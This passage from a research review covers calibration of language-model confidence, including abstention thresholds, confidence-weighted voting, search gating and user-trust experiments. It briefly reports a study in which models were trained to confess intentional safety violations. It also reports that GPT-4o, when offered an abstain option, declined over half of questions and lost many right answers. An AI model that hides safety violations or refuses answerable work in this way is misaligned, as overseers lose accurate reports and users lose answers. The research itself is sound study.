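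Training on a single dataset transferred less well and sometimes made the answers less accurate. When GPT-4.1-mini was trained only on trivia, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 21% to 6%. Its AUROC on those problems rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but it made so many new errors that the rise is weak evidence that it had become better at recognising the errors it already made.

### What the correction for accuracy adds

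The researchers also trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement between its samples, without correcting for accuracy, which is confidence alignment in the strict sense. The questions and answers stayed the same, and only the target numbers changed.

| Dataset | AUROC, raw agreement | AUROC, corrected | ECE, raw agreement | ECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
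| GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The correction greatly reduced ECE but made no clear difference to AUROC. This is expected if accuracy rises steadily with agreement, because the correction then rescales the targets without changing their order. The graded answers corrected the scale of the confidence numbers, but the ability to sort right answers from wrong ones came from the model's own consistency.

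For a developer without an answer key, this result is encouraging for discrimination but not for calibration. The model trained on raw agreement learned the overconfidence of its target, which had an ECE of 0.32 on MMLU-Pro and 0.33 on GSM8K. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed from the test sets. On the full datasets, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27.

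### Do models have the information at all?

If training mainly teaches models to report signals they already have, those signals limit what training can achieve. In their 2026 essay, Yona and colleagues argue that this limit may be low for factual questions. They believe that most progress on factual accuracy has come from models storing more facts, and that models have improved little at recognising where their knowledge ends. They conjecture that models may lack the information to separate all their true statements from their errors.

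Their main evidence is the AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 they find for confidence signals on realistic factual questions. They cite the average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, a maximum of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. At such levels, a model that declined to answer whenever it might be wrong would also withhold many right answers.

Yona and colleagues also point out that probes for truthfulness generalise poorly to new data, and that models make some factual errors with high internal confidence. In another study they cite, researchers trained models to confess to intentional safety violations, but the models did not learn to confess to factual errors as well. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that training can't make a model report errors it does not represent internally. This is plausible but uncertain, because the models may have represented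 their factual errors and the training may have failed to teach them to report those errors.

Yax and colleagues propose a mechanism for such a limit. A model learns from text that contains falsehoods, so it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal for both. In that case, no amount of training to report that signal would distinguish its false beliefs from its true ones.

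The opposing view is that models do encode truth and researchers haven't yet found the right way to read it. A range drawn from published methods can't rule this out, because it shows only what those methods have achieved. Yona and colleagues agree that looking for a better method is worthwhile, but doubt that one representation of truth covers the many obscure facts on which models fail. They conclude that models should at least state the uncertainty they have, which doesn't depend on finding a way to read truth from the model.

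Mathematics provides no clear counterexample. After calibration training, the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-70B reached an AUROC of 0.83 or 0.84 on GSM8K, depending on the training mix, which is within the range for factual questions but near the top. The correlation of 0.99 in Yax and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is much more impressive, but it isn't an AUROC and applies to questions very similar to those in training.

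Yona and colleagues restrict their argument to factual recall and set reasoning errors aside, so even a much higher score on mathematics would not refute it. The restriction makes sense because a slip in a calculation often changes from one attempt to the next, and a model can catch it by working through the problem again, whereas a wrongly learned date may come back unchanged every time. Still, maths isn't always easier to judge. Across the full datasets, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.82 on TriviaQA for Llama-3.1-70B, but the figures were the other way round for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

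Results on factual questions challenge the conjecture more strongly. Xi and colleagues reached 0.93 on TriviaQA, well above 0.85, so the range is not an upper limit for every set of facts. But their probe had trained on graded TriviaQA answers, and the average on three other factual datasets was 0.78. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that knowledge of errors is best on questions close to the training questions. To overturn the conjecture, a model would have to score well above 0.85 on obscure facts unlike any in its confidence training, without changing its answers.

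## When confidence improves the decisions built on it

A system can become more accurate even if the model's answers stay the same. Software can use the model's confidence to withhold doubtful answers, weight some answers more than others, or send a question elsewhere. The benefit depends on the software's decision rule as well as on the confidence, and the rule can often use a signal that the model doesn't express in words.

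### Declining to answer

The imagined model states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, then states 30% on another 50 and gets 15 right. If the software shows only answers with at least 50% confidence, users see 50 answers, 45 of them right. Accuracy on the answers shown rises from 60% to 90%, but accuracy on all questions falls from 60% to 45% because the software hides 15 right answers along with 35 wrong ones.

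Abstention can never raise accuracy on all questions, since nothing replaces the answers it removes. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and an abstention earns 0. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

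With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and abstaining on the half of the questions it is less sure about raises the model's score from 20 points to 40. With $\lambda = 0.25$ the threshold is 20%, so the model should answer every question. It then scores 50 points, compared with 43.75 if it abstains on the doubtful half.

Yona and colleagues simulated how many right answers a model loses by abstaining when its confidence is low. They used 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, and then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly. At an AUROC of 0.71, raising the confidence threshold until errors fell from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it dropped below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

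The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At that point the model answers 36% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are wrong. Limiting wrong answers to 5% of the answers shown would lose far more right answers, about 97% of them with the same two distributions, although this figure depends heavily on how often wrong answers get the very highest scores.

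A model that decides for itself when to abstain may lose many right answers for a small gain in accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It got 63.7% right. They then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by only 5 points, to 69.1%, while its number of right answers fell by more than half.

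A threshold on token probability, applied outside the model, might have worked much better. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o's token probability had an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure holds for the test questions, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, showing the same number of answers, chosen for their high token probability, would give an accuracy of about 94%. The warning in the prompt may explain some of the shortfall, because it could have led the model to look for faulty questions as well as to doubt its answers.

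A model also has reason to abstain when a question has no answer, for example because it rests on a false premise, but the model's confidence in its answer may not reflect this. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) therefore proposes two scores, one for whether the question can be answered and one for whether the answer is right, each with its own threshold. A rule based on answer confidence alone met the limits on both kinds of error for only three of five models.

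### Voting among sampled answers

When software samples several answers to one question, it can add up the confidence behind each answer instead of counting votes. Suppose a model answers A three times, with confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, and B twice, with 0.9 and 0.8. A wins a plain vote by three to two, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 1.1. If B is right, weighting the votes has corrected an error without changing any of the sampled answers.

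If the model had stated 0.7 each time, the totals would be 2.1 for A and 1.4 for B, the same three-to-two ratio as the plain vote. Any other constant would give the same ratio. Confidence can also vary between questions without affecting any vote, as long as it is the same for every sample of a given question.

In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. Its calibration is perfect, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUROC is 0.95. Yet a confidence-weighted vote would give the same results as a plain one, because all answers to the same question would have the same weight.

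They tested weighted voting on nine open models without any confidence training, using two sets of maths problems, a set of exam questions and a set of mixed reasoning tasks. Each model wrote its reasoning and answer first and then rated them, so both kinds of vote used the same answers. The researchers turned the confidences $c_i$ for a question into weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}},$$

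where a large $T$ makes the weights almost equal and a very small one lets the most confident answer decide alone. They chose $T$ for each model and type of confidence on a tenth of the data. The table shows averages for votes among ten samples. "Within-question discrimination" is how often the right answer had the higher confidence when a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared. The researchers rescaled the confidences before computing ECE.

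| Source of confidence | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Relative gain in accuracy | Saving in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 0.8% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 1.1% | 46% |

Of the four methods, the one with the best-calibrated confidence was the least useful for voting. Ranking the methods by within-question discrimination matched their order of usefulness, with P(True), an internal signal, doing best. The gain in accuracy was still small, since a relative gain of 1.1% would take a model from 70% to about 70.8%. The larger benefit was reduced computation. A plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match ten samples weighted by P(True).

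The size of the differences between confidences matters as well as their order. Suppose the five confidences in the example were 0.94, 0.93 and 0.94 for A, and 0.99 and 0.98 for B. The order is almost the same as before, but A wins again, by 2.81 to 1.97, when the confidences are added up. Using the formula with $T = 0.05$ puts B back ahead. The formula helped P(True) so much because P(True) tends to give similar values to different answers. Without the formula, the saving with P(True) was 32% instead of 46%.

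Damani and colleagues tried weighted voting with the model they had trained on HotpotQA with RLCR, their reward for correctness and calibration. They averaged accuracy over seven datasets and compared five ways of choosing an answer:

- the most common answer
- the answer with the highest stated confidence
- the answer with the highest average token likelihood
- a vote weighted by that likelihood
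- a vote weighted by stated confidence

The last of the five methods did best, and all five improved with more samples. Damani and colleagues conclude that better calibration leads to more accurate votes. But their comparison doesn't isolate calibration, because every method used answers from the same trained model. It shows that RLCR's stated confidence carried information that the vote count and the likelihood lacked, but not whether P(True) from the same model would have done as well without a trained confidence number.

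A later experiment gives another reason to separate the effect of confidence from the rest of the training. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write several different answers in one reply. On programming tasks, its first answer was right 49% of the time when the reward covered only correctness and 48% when it also covered confidence. Models trained to give a single answer scored 29% and 27% respectively. Almost all of the gain therefore came from writing several answers, and none from stating how likely each was to be right.

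### Searching or handing over

Unlike abstention, passing doubtful questions to a person or a search tool can raise accuracy on all questions. Suppose an expert would get 80% right in both halves of the imagined test. If the system keeps the 50 answers the model gave with 90% confidence and sends the other 50 questions to the expert, it gets 45 + 40 = 85 right. The model alone would get 60 and the expert alone would get 80, so the combination beats both, and the expert answers only half the questions.

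The same arithmetic applies to search. If answers based on a web search were right 70% of the time in both halves, searching every time would give 70 right answers, and searching only when confidence was 30% would give 80. Always searching can lower accuracy because irrelevant passages can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Searching also takes time and costs money. In their essay, Yona and colleagues write that current agents (models that act through tools) systematically overuse search, and argue that awareness of uncertainty should govern when agents search and how much weight they give the results.

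A simple version of this rule compares the model's confidence in a direct answer with a threshold chosen on a small set of questions. The model answers directly when its confidence is above the threshold and uses its tools when it is below. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a system and warns that one calibration rule may not be enough. Confidence that a search is worthwhile can be too high while confidence in the final answer is too low, or the reverse, and a needless search has different consequences from a false answer.

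Search can also distort the confidence that a system uses to decide whether to keep searching. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that evidence-fetching tools such as web search make agents systematically overconfident, and attributes this to noise in the retrieved information. An agent might therefore stop searching because it has found some text, even if the text doesn't settle the question.

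To learn whether better calibration improves such a system, researchers have to keep everything else the same. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) recalibrates one stated confidence score while keeping the search rule fixed and replaying the same evidence. Any change of action must then come from the new numbers, but it would not prove that calibration was necessary. If recalibration lowers every 85% to 30%, a rule that searches below 50% will start searching on those questions. Raising the threshold to 90% without changing the confidence would also trigger those searches.

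*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares trained and untrained signals for deciding when a model should search. Its trained model can write a special marker of uncertainty that triggers a search. The alternatives included a probe on the original model's activations and several existing search rules, which detected some failures without training the model. The trained marker was competitive with them at finding errors, and the answers without the marker were the most accurate.

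### Whether models act on their own confidence

In the examples so far, software outside the model mostly applies the rule, but an agent that works on its own would have to apply it itself. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, adjust their decisions to how serious a mistake would be.

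Wang and colleagues used a prompt that offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer, and asked for a numerical confidence. They varied only $\lambda$, from near zero to 100. The model had to work out the confidence above which answering would score better on average than abstaining, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The questions came from GSM8K, the difficult science set GPQA Diamond, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

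Stated confidence stayed almost constant as the penalty for wrong answers rose, as it should, because the stakes don't affect whether an answer is right. The models should have abstained more often as the penalty rose, but they rarely abstained even at the highest penalties. Instructing them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then kept the answers and confidences but applied the threshold themselves. The table shows scores for five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. They divided the scores by $1+\lambda$ to make them comparable across penalties.

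| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score with the model's decisions | Score with the threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

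The scores show how often the models answered when they should not have. After the division by $1+\lambda$, a wrong answer subtracts slightly less than 1 point, so GPT-5-nano's score of −0.69 means that it answered at least 69% of the questions wrongly, even though its average stated confidence was only 51%.

The outside threshold improved every model's score by 0.31 to 0.69, but this is weak evidence that stated confidence can pick out right answers. A system that never answered would score 0, which is higher than any of the ten models scored with the threshold. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 because its confidence was so low that the threshold rejected nearly all its answers. A high share of fitting decisions is not always a good sign either. A model that states 100% on every question and always answers is perfectly consistent, however often it is wrong. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest share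 of fitting decisions in the table and the lowest score.

GPQA Diamond gives better evidence. The outside threshold raised models' average scores across all penalties by 0.02 to 0.16, and nine of the ten models then averaged above 0. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from 0.16 to 0.26.

Kumaran and colleagues found a much closer link between confidence and decisions. Token probability and stated confidence each predicted which questions GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen models would decline, even after accounting for the other. The researchers also showed that changing a model's confidence can change its decisions. Steering Gemma's activations towards high confidence cut its abstention rate to 7.0%, while steering them towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

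Their models also responded to different thresholds when the prompt told them to pass a question to an all-knowing adviser if their confidence was below a given percentage, but the response was far from exact. GPT-4o was as likely to pass a question on as to answer it when its internal confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the threshold until the researchers reworded the prompt.

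The two studies are compatible, because a model may abstain mainly on its least confident answers and still abstain about as often whether the penalty for an error is 100 points or 1. Wang and colleagues left the models to derive the threshold from the penalty, whereas Kumaran and colleagues supplied it. The studies also used different models and questions. Repeating the penalty experiment with the threshold written into the prompt would show whether the models fail at the calculation or at acting on the result. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's decisions may follow an internal confidence that differs from its stated confidence.

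### Calibration, discrimination or neither

If developers can choose a threshold on graded questions, they need discrimination but not calibration. The overconfident model that states 95% on the 50 questions it mostly gets right, and 85% on the 50 it mostly gets wrong, supports the same decisions as the calibrated one if developers set the threshold at 90% instead of 50%.

Calibration becomes necessary when the threshold comes from somewhere else, such as how serious an error would be or how often an expert is right. If the rule were to hand over every question on which the model's confidence is below the expert's 80% success rate, the overconfident model would hand over none, and the system would get 60 questions right instead of 85.

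Calibration can be useful even without discrimination if the stakes vary. The model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% still gives a system enough information to answer every question when an error loses 1 point and none when it loses 10. On 100 questions, the system would score 20 in the first case and 0 in the second, while answering regardless would score 20 and −340. This effect may account for part of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, where Wang and colleagues averaged over a wide range of penalties.

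Confidence helps with voting only if it separates right from wrong answers to the same question, on a scale that spreads those answers out. A developer can learn little about this from an overall AUROC, and even less from ECE.

In all of these uses, deciding software with access to an internal signal can use it instead of a stated number. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer tokens in Damani and colleagues' RLVR model had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence, so a developer could have set a threshold on that probability without any confidence training. The average token probability did worse elsewhere, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.68 on unfamiliar tasks, and 0.52 against 0.67 for the models trained and tested on maths.

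When token probabilities are unavailable, one can estimate confidence by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how often they agree, but this multiplies the computation needed for each answer. The case for training a model's stated confidence is strongest when the decision-maker has only the text of a single reply.

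## What stated confidence does to users' trust and decisions

Software applies a confidence threshold exactly as written, but a person may treat "80%" as near certainty, ignore it, or pay more attention to the length of the explanation beside it. Better confidence figures therefore don't necessarily lead to better decisions, so researchers have to test their effect on people separately.

### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

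Trust is a user's belief that a model will help with a task, and the model is trustworthy to the extent that it can. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, adapt Lee and See's older account of trust in machines. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that and undertrust when it falls short of it. Increasing users' trust in a system is therefore an improvement only if they trusted it too little before.

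Reliance is how people act on an AI's advice, and it is appropriate when they follow right advice and reject wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measures it by asking people for their own answer, showing them the AI's answer and letting them change their minds. Among the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that they reject.

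Suppose a user disagrees with a model on 20 questions, and the model is right on 12 of them and wrong on 8. The user switches to the model's answer on 9 of the 12 and 4 of the 8, so under-reliance is 25% and over-reliance is 50%. If a new display leads the user to switch every time, under-reliance falls to zero and over-reliance rises to 100%. The user now agrees with the model more often but no longer distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

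People's reports of their own trust are a poor substitute for these measures. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 49% of those who used language models said that false answers had not changed their trust, while another 31% described a significant loss of trust. The survey didn't measure whether any of them accepted fewer false answers as a result. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that calibration scores are also often not enough to reveal the risk of overreliance.

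### What people read into an explanation

Most replies come with an explanation and no confidence figure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from such a reply whether the answer is right. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured internal confidence by the probability of the chosen option on exam questions and by P(True) on trivia.

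When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates of whether the answers were correct had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so readers did not get most of the information about errors contained in the models' probabilities. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Participants' estimates rose with both the confidence expressed and the length, although the longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and the expression of confidence.

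The researchers then simulated confidence alignment by keeping only people's estimates from cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" on a question where that confidence was low. These estimates were better calibrated than those based on ordinary explanations, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence that aligned wording can improve users' judgement. But each participant saw a mixture of matching and mismatched replies. Someone who could learn over time that a model's wording was reliable might respond differently.

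On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's. Their accuracy did not improve when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They agreed with the model in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

When users have to supply an answer, knowing that the model's answer is doubtful helps only if they can find a better one. The imagined model gets 45 of 50 questions right when it states 90% confidence and 15 of 50 when it states 30%. Suppose a user accepts the confident answers and replaces the others with her own. If she gets 35% of those right, which is what untrained online workers scored on similar exam questions, she ends up with 62.5 right answers on average, compared with 60 if she had copied all the model's answers. If she only had to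 mark each answer as acceptable or not, accepting the confident answers and rejecting the others would give 80 right decisions. Experiments in which people accept or reject answers can therefore show much larger benefits from stated confidence than those in which people have to supply an answer.

### Showing an overconfident rating

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when people see a model's stated confidence next to its answer. The study used automatically generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Participants answered each question, estimated the probability that they were right, and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others saw the answer with the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither.

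The models gave confidence ratings when asked, but these were too high and were neither calibrated nor aligned with an internal signal. Seeing a model's answer, with or without the rating, raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Adding the rating brought no significant further gain in accuracy, but it made people more overconfident. The gap between their average confidence and their accuracy grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the rating. In a separate group without AI help, the gap was about 4 points.

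The effect came from people who had been unsure of their own answers. In this group, the answer alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0. The answer with the rating raised them by 11.9 and 14.1. People who were already confident hardly changed in accuracy or overconfidence.

The ratings contained useful information, but on a misleading scale. When GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 stated full confidence, they were right about 80% to 86% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by around 25 points for every 10-point drop in stated confidence, so an answer rated at 85% would be right about half the time. In line with this, answers rated between 80% and 90% did not improve participants' accuracy but did make them more overconfident. A calibrated display would have shown about 50% for such answers. Sun and colleagues did not test one, so their experiment is evidence against displaying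 raw ratings rather than against stated confidence in general.

People can also feel more confident in their own decisions when an AI is more certain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.9 out of 7 on average when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation they saw made no difference to this confidence or to how much they said they relied on the system.

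### Confidence in words, steps and whole answers

A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, and a single percentage hides the difference. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with a response from GPT-4o-mini. Four of the responses were right and four were wrong. All participants read the same responses, but they saw one of four displays, with 48 people in each group:

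- no confidence information
- words shaded according to the probability the model gave them
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a stated confidence for each
- one stated confidence for the whole answer

The word shading displayed internal confidence directly, so it matched by design. The other two displays used the model's own ratings, with an adjustment for the diagram. The researchers did not select responses for good calibration. The table gives the averages estimated by their statistical models.

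| Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

Word shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, while the other displays made no significant difference. With shading, participants followed 5.9 points more of the right answers and 5.6 points more of the wrong ones. Because half the answers were wrong, this barely changed the accuracy of their decisions. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same shift would have raised that accuracy from about 76% to 79%, even though participants were no better at spotting errors. Accuracy can therefore rise just because people follow a mostly correct AI more often.

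None of the differences in final accuracy were statistically significant, but each group made only 384 decisions, so the study could easily have missed a real change of 5 points in either direction. The rise in agreement also needs replication, because it was significant only at the usual 5% level and the study tested many outcomes.

Participants could check the AI's answers by searching the web or opening links in its response. Those who saw the diagram of reasoning steps searched on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no confidence information. They also opened links less often, but the size of that effect is unclear because the paper's overall rates don't match its separate rates for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge reliability instead of checking other sources. This is a risk if the model that made a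 mistake also supplied the confidence shown in the diagram.

Besides changing the level of detail, the diagram rearranged the response into a set of linked arguments and used a different kind of confidence from the word shading. Any of these differences could have reduced checking. The researchers chose the displays to reflect how each kind of confidence normally appears, which makes the comparison realistic but makes it harder to identify why checking fell.

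Participants in all four groups reported similar confidence in the AI's responses and similar trust at the end. Their confidence in their own answers was 4.25 out of 5 without confidence information, 4.09 with one figure for the whole answer and 3.96 with the diagram. A questionnaire about trust alone would not have shown the increase in agreement or the drop in checking.

### Adapting to the user's level of trust

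Even a perfectly calibrated percentage may not lead people to rely on a system appropriately, because their earlier experience with it also influences them. Srinivasan and Thomason studied this in sequences of 30 problems. Members of the public answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose between possible diagnoses. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

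In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its calibration. They drew a confidence between 50% and 95% for each problem and made the AI give the right answer with that probability. In an overconfident version for the science questions, the AI was right less often than its displayed confidence implied. For example, when it displayed 95% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time.

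The doctors saw the calibrated version, but their use of its advice varied with how much they trusted it. In cases where they first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. In the same cases, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. These are correlations, so some of the difference may come from people who tend to distrust advice and would have rejected it anyway.

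Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what the AI displayed according to the user's last trust rating. The AI added an argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions, with 30 people in each group. Both groups saw the model's confidence, measured as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. They displayed this internal signal directly, without training the model to state it.

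| When the person and the model first disagreed | Confidence only | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy of final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In these cases, people's decisions improved as well as their feelings about the system. Both groups saw the confidence figure, so the improvement came from the explanations. The size of the gain is less certain than it looks in the table, because it covers only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may have changed which people reached those moments and how often.

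In the experiments with a simulated AI, explanations were more effective when adapted to users' trust than when shown on every question. Constantly showing the doctors supporting arguments made their decisions less accurate. On the science questions, making people wait ten seconds when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when their trust was low.

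Using this method outside an experiment would require a measure of how much the user trusts the system. The researchers tried to infer trust from earlier interactions, but their best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Users outside an experiment also rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right.

The experiments don't show whether calibration itself helped. The overconfident AI led to more moments of low trust, but it was also less accurate than the calibrated one (64% versus 71%). Users may have been reacting to its mistakes rather than to the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy.

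### The same model before and after training

No known experiment has shown real users the same language model before and after confidence alignment. The closest comparison comes from *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), which trained Mistral-7B to sound convincing when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong.

The researchers sampled ten replies to each trivia question and removed the answer from the text. A second model, acting as a listener, then decided whether to accept each reply based mainly on how it sounded. An answer key supplied the correct decision. The researchers used DPO to train the first model to favour right replies that the listener accepted and wrong replies that it rejected. They ranked right replies that the listener rejected below these, and wrong replies that it accepted last. The training target therefore combined correctness with the listener model's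 reaction and did not use the first model's internal confidence.

In the human test, five online workers accepted or rejected the original and trained models' answers to 100 questions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded the models' answers to questions the workers could already answer.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
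| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 41 of 79 (52%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |

People relied on the model more appropriately, rejecting many more wrong answers and almost no more right ones. The share of right answers hardly changed, so it can't explain this improvement. But only five people took part, and some of the benefit may come from replies that gave no answer. On a larger test, the trained model gave no answer to 25% of questions, compared with under 1% for the original. People can easily reject "I don't know" without noticing finer differences in confidence. The researchers also trained a version for correctness alone but didn't show it to the workers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated listener.

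Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, compared calibrated and uncalibrated versions of a small neural network, rather than a language model, that predicted rain or loan repayments. In the rain experiment, 30 people saw each version. They read 20 forecasts, said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and rated their trust after learning whether it had rained. Calibration cut the network's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 and left its accuracy at about 80%.

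People reported no more trust in the calibrated forecasts, and calibration alone did not bring their decisions closer to the predictions. Their decisions moved closer when Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the displayed numbers using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. With the researchers' setting, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, so the display would show about 90% to convey 79%.

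The most influential numbers were not the accurate ones, which raises a question about calibration as a goal. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstating an AI's confidence improved people's accuracy. But people can follow a forecast more closely without making better decisions. An inflated number can help people who underuse good advice, and it will mislead anyone who takes it literally or passes it to software that does.

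A direct test of confidence alignment would keep the model's answers fixed and show different groups the original confidence figures, the aligned figures, or the aligned figures shuffled among the questions. The shuffled figures would show whether users rejected more wrong answers only because lower confidence led them to reject more answers overall. The test would also have to be larger than most of these experiments. Researchers would need about 1,400 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 65% to 70%. In practice they would need more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

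## The case for and against confidence alignment as a safety goal

The argument for treating confidence alignment as a safety goal has four premises:

- a model has an internal confidence that researchers can measure
- a stated confidence that departs from it misleads the reader
- people and software act on the stated confidence
- training can close the gap with little loss of accuracy

If all of these hold, developers can make models more honest without knowing which answers are right. This would help most on questions whose answers nobody can check. Yona and colleagues expect models' work to become harder for users to check as models improve, so they describe honest communication of uncertainty as a safety requirement.

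### An error offered with doubt

Yona and colleagues call their goal faithful uncertainty, and it starts from a narrower definition of hallucination. Many researchers use the word for any false statement by a model, but Yona and colleagues use it only for a false statement made without appropriate qualification. They consider a false answer with a fitting hedge to be a hypothesis for the reader to check.

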